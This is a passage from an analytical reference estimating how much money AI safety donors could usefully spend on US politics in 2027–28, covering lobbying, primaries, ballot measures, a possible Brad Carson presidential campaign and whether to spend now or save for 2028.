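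These totals show how much people were willing to spend, but they are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Candidates and parties raise most of it for hundreds of separate races, and much of it pays for advertisements to counter other advertisements. If both sides in a race double their budgets, the total doubles and the result may not change. Musk's figure has the same weakness, because nobody knows what effect his last $100 million had. A safety donor who split $445 million among 20 good candidates could spend about $22 million on each, more than the safety super PACs spent on Alex Bores.

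### An estimate for each route

The table gives this reference's own estimate of how much AI safety donors could spend well per year, averaged over 2027 and 2028. The lower figures are for a case where existing groups grow modestly, and the upper figures are for one where donors quickly build many new groups. Spending beyond the upper figures would still achieve something, but probably much less per dollar.

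| Route | Yearly range | Assumption | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped gifts to candidates | $4–35 million | 300 donors giving $25,000 each over two years, up to 1,000 giving $70,000 | Willing donors, then candidates |
| Primaries | $8–45 million | 15 races at $1 million, up to 30 at $3 million | Candidates |
| General elections | $5–50 million | 10 races at $1 million, up to 25 at $4 million | Close races where the candidates differ on AI |
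| Lobbying, states and Washington | $15–60 million | 10 states at $0.5 million and $10 million in Washington, up to 30 states at $1 million and $30 million | Experienced staff |
| Ballot measures | $5–75 million | One Californian petition traded for a law, up to a full campaign there and two in smaller states | Election dates and states that allow them |
| Issue advertising | $10–100 million | One campaign slightly larger than the Future of Life Institute's, up to ten | Bills about to come to a vote |
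| Movement groups | $10–60 million | 10 groups at $1 million, up to 20 at $3 million | Experienced organisers |
| Foreign capitals | $5–30 million | 10 capitals at $0.5 million, up to 10 at $2 million and $10 million in Brussels | Staff, then lawmakers to brief |
| **Total** | **$62–455 million** | | |

The $3 million limit on a primary comes from Eric Neyman's figures for Bores. At $300 a vote, $3 million would gain 10,000 votes, or 11% of the turnout he expected. A candidate who needs more help than that is probably weak, and each further vote costs more. The number of races is a guess. Pigman reported in February 2026 that Public First planned to support 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races, and it ended up supporting 17 for Congress. State races may account for some of the difference, but 30 good congressional primaries in one cycle would be a big increase from 17.

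The estimate for issue advertising is the least certain. Airtime is always for sale, so the limit on useful spending depends on how quickly the ads' effects fade and how often a vote is coming soon enough for them to matter. At the price of promoting a YouTube video, $100 million a year would buy a little over two minutes of each American's attention annually. Lobbying has a firmer limit, because new lobbyists need time to earn legislators' trust and many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year.

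Spending can't reach all the upper figures at once, because campaigns, lobbying teams and movement groups would hire from the same small pool of people who understand both AI and politics. A reasonable middle estimate is the geometric mean of the two totals, about $170 million a year, or $340 million over the 2028 election cycle. In the 2026 cycle, safety-minded groups had roughly $90 million for politics, counting Public First's $63 million, the budgets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, and the Future of Life Institute's advertising at its maximum. If the assumptions hold, politics could use nearly four times that much in the 2028 cycle.

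### Signs of saturation in 2026

AI political groups seem to have had more money in 2026 than they could usefully spend. The networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October, and Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent. In Neyman's model, the price of adding one percentage point to Bores's chance of winning more than tripled in six months.

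Sledge's interviewees preferred another explanation for the first two facts, that the networks had realised how much the public disliked AI. If opponents can tell voters that an AI billionaire paid for an advertisement, the advertisement may lose the candidate more votes than it gains. A network worried about this would avoid close races and give to safe candidates, who can lose some votes and still win. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe candidates. The close races may still have had plenty of room for money from other donors.

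Other groups' spending favours this explanation. Fairshake, the crypto network, spent about three times as much as Leading the Future in the same elections. Much of that money achieved little, but not because Fairshake lacked races to enter. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which campaigned against the AI industry, readily entered competitive districts, although neither spent enough to show where returns start to fall.

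The networks may also have had a sensible plan, since outside money probably does more in a primary than in a general election, and a group that plans to spend in the 2028 elections has reason to save some money. Sledge's count also stops a few days before the vote, so it misses any later spending.

The rising price in the Bores race is better evidence of saturation, though it comes from one unusually expensive contest and rests on one man's assumptions. Unpopularity would also limit safety donors less than it limits the industry, since most voters want safeguards. It could still affect them, because voters seldom tell Anthropic's money apart from the rest of the industry's. The 2028 primaries could help distinguish between the explanations. If a group funded mainly by unions or small donors kept improving its candidates' margins as it added money, the source of the money would be the likeliest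 reason for the 2026 retreat.

### Are advocates short of money?

Some safety advocates say they are "not capital constrained", which McHugh took to mean that they have practically unlimited money for politics. But *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots groups, both charities and advocacy nonprofits, as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates thinks a group that is always short of money stops planning ambitious work, and that new grants would help most if they came within weeks.

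Gates founded a grassroots group and so has a stake in the argument. Most of the groups in the post also described their own work, and nobody independently checked their claims. But the two accounts do not really conflict, because the shortage is small by the donors' standards. Giving 20 movement groups $1 million each would cost $20 million, about what safety super PACs spent on one House primary.

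Money may not reach these groups because too few people decide where it goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and expected them to soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or $17–33 million each. A grant of $100,000 to a new protest group can take as long to assess as a grant of $10 million to an established institute, so a busy grantmaker will tend to choose the institute. The job also includes finding founders and helping them start organisations, which takes even longer.

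Legal restrictions explain more of the shortage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Scott Alexander wrote that billionaires and institutions already fund most of the obvious causes, but candidates and some partisan groups need small donors because they cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money. A foundation with $1 billion cannot give a congressional candidate $7,000. A movement can therefore have far more foundation money than it can use and still lack money that candidates can legally accept.

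Groups that criticise the labs may find it hardest to raise money. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argued that researchers and nonprofits avoid criticising Anthropic because they fear losing grants or jobs. It also called Anthropic's leadership roughly the field's only funder, which is an exaggeration because Dustin Moskovitz has given so much. The fear is still plausible, and if it is justified, groups that want to halt the labs' work would be short of money even after the new fortunes arrive.

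The claim that money is no constraint also assumes that the fortunes will last. Austin Chen of Manifund raised this problem at a strategy summit in October 2026. His *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), published the next month, asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's older funders, are also heavily invested in AI, so one crash could reduce funding from both old and new donors.

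At the listing price, Nan Ransohoff's 10% rule gives about $25 billion a year from the Anthropic shares set aside for public benefit. If the share price fell 80%, it would give $5 billion. If 2% of that went to AI safety, the whole field would get $100 million from Anthropic's shareholders, less than the middle estimate for politics alone. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter much, because a crash could mean that AI was advancing more slowly and the money was needed less urgently. But a group that had hired 50 people could still have to dismiss 40 of them. Political groups should ask for several years' money in cash rather than plan around pledges of stock.

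### A presidential campaign by Brad Carson

Only a presidential campaign could use hundreds of millions of dollars from AI safety donors in a single election cycle. Some of these donors are urging Brad Carson of Public First to seek the 2028 Democratic nomination, though McHugh reports that he has not made a final decision.

Brad Carson served two terms in the House for eastern Oklahoma and lost a Senate race in 2004, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). He later ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses, won a Bronze Star as a naval intelligence officer in Iraq, worked at the Defense Department and became president of the University of Tulsa. He left the university in 2025 to lead Americans for Responsible Innovation full time. McHugh thinks any credible attempt would need much of the safety donors' cash because so few voters know Carson.

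Carson's backers are betting that AI will dominate the 2028 election. In David Shor's polling, which Zvi reproduced this autumn, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, up from 29th in June. Shor said its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Attention from a week of news can fade, however, and AI would still have to overtake the cost of living and the state of democracy. Even if it did, better-known Democrats could adopt the issue and most of Carson's proposals.

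The money would also be awkward to use. At the 2026 primary limit of $3,500 per donor, a campaign needs more than 14,000 donors giving the maximum to raise $50 million. Larger gifts would have to go through a super PAC, whose advertisements Carson might have to disown under the party's new debate rule. Federal law bars a committee that a candidate established or controls from raising and spending unlimited money in federal elections. Lawyers would argue over whether this ban covers Public First's super PACs, so cautious donors would start a new super PAC that Carson had no part in. Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation would lose their best-known leader.

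A candidate can run mainly to draw attention to an issue. Jay Inslee, then governor of Washington state, sought the 2020 Democratic nomination almost entirely on climate change. He raised less than $10 million and dropped out before anyone voted, but Elizabeth Warren took up much of his climate plan and his former staff founded an advocacy group to promote it. A similar campaign by Carson could make other candidates answer questions about AI. It would need good staff and enough support to reach the debates, which might cost $20–50 million.

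Spending $300 million would be harder to justify. In 2020, heavy spending quickly made Bloomberg and Steyer known, but then it stopped helping them. If a heavily funded Carson won 2% of the vote, politicians would also have a reason to think that voters do not care about AI. His opponents would describe him as the candidate of Anthropic's shareholders, and Democratic primary voters would also hear that Carson's group spent millions on Republicans in 2026, as McHugh notes. A campaign on Inslee's scale would be worth some donors' money, but the rest would still need another use.

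### Comparing the ceiling with the flow

The share of the new money that politics could use depends mostly on how much of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year goes to AI safety.

| Money for AI safety each year | Share politics could use, middle estimate ($170 million) | Share at the upper total ($455 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $3.7 billion (a tenth) | 5% | 12% |
| $740 million (a fiftieth) | 23% | 61% |

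If the donors gave as slowly as Rob Reich says rich Americans usually do, a fiftieth would be only $80–120 million. Politics could use all of it, but only because the donors would be giving far less overall.

How much the OpenAI Foundation will contribute is now harder to predict. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will not list its shares until it can make confident claims about the safety of its models, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*. The company is seeking private money at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, which would make the foundation's 26% worth about $364 billion, but the foundation would have to find private buyers for any shares it sold to fund its spending. Anthropic's shareholders will probably provide most of the new political money before 2028.

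### Spending now or saving for 2028

Once most Anthropic employees can sell their shares, about 18 months before the presidential election, they could spend steadily or save most of the money for 2028.

People who expect AI to change the world very soon see little point in saving money. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that after a METR study of accelerating AI research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his baseline for an "intelligence explosion" to 2027. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, wrote of a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks many people have overreacted and advises preparing for both upheaval in 2027 and a mostly normal 2029.

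If a donor sees a 30% chance that the decisive events will happen before November 2028, a dollar she saves until then has to achieve at least 1.43 times as much as it would now (1 divided by 0.7) to justify waiting. If she keeps it in Anthropic stock, with a 10% chance of an 80% fall and no expected gain otherwise, the figure rises to 1.55. She can avoid that increase by selling the shares early and holding cash, since selling does not commit her to spending.

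Whether 2028 offers such a bonus depends on how the money is spent. Building organisations is worth more early, because a lobbyist hired in 2027 has a year to get to know the people who will matter in 2028. Several states, including Texas, hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a group that misses 2027 has to wait until 2029. Lawmakers are also unusually willing to listen. Zvi quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing a Washington meeting that began with one representative and grew until about six had come by to ask questions.

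Some political opportunities will close before the new money arrives. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is considering a special legislative session on AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*. Safety advocates most want a limit on the speed of automated AI research, which Newsom's recommendations mention only as a possible future step. He leaves office in January 2027, and most Anthropic staff cannot sell their shares until that spring, so existing funders would have to pay for any campaign.

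The case for waiting is strongest for advertising, because an advertisement shown in 2027 will have lost nearly all its effect by November 2028. Spending on elections early would also give the industry time to raise money in response. But presidential campaigns will buy a lot of airtime in autumn 2028 and push up its price. The saved money is probably best spent in the primaries, which begin early that year, when voters know less about the candidates.

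A reasonable plan would spend about $100 million of the $340 million in 2027, mostly on staff, state lobbying and movement groups, and keep the remaining $240 million for 2028. As Leicht suggests, donors could announce the 2028 money now, with a short list of policy aims agreed with a few allies. A firm promise would let groups hire before the money arrived, and donors would keep the cash if no good candidate appeared.
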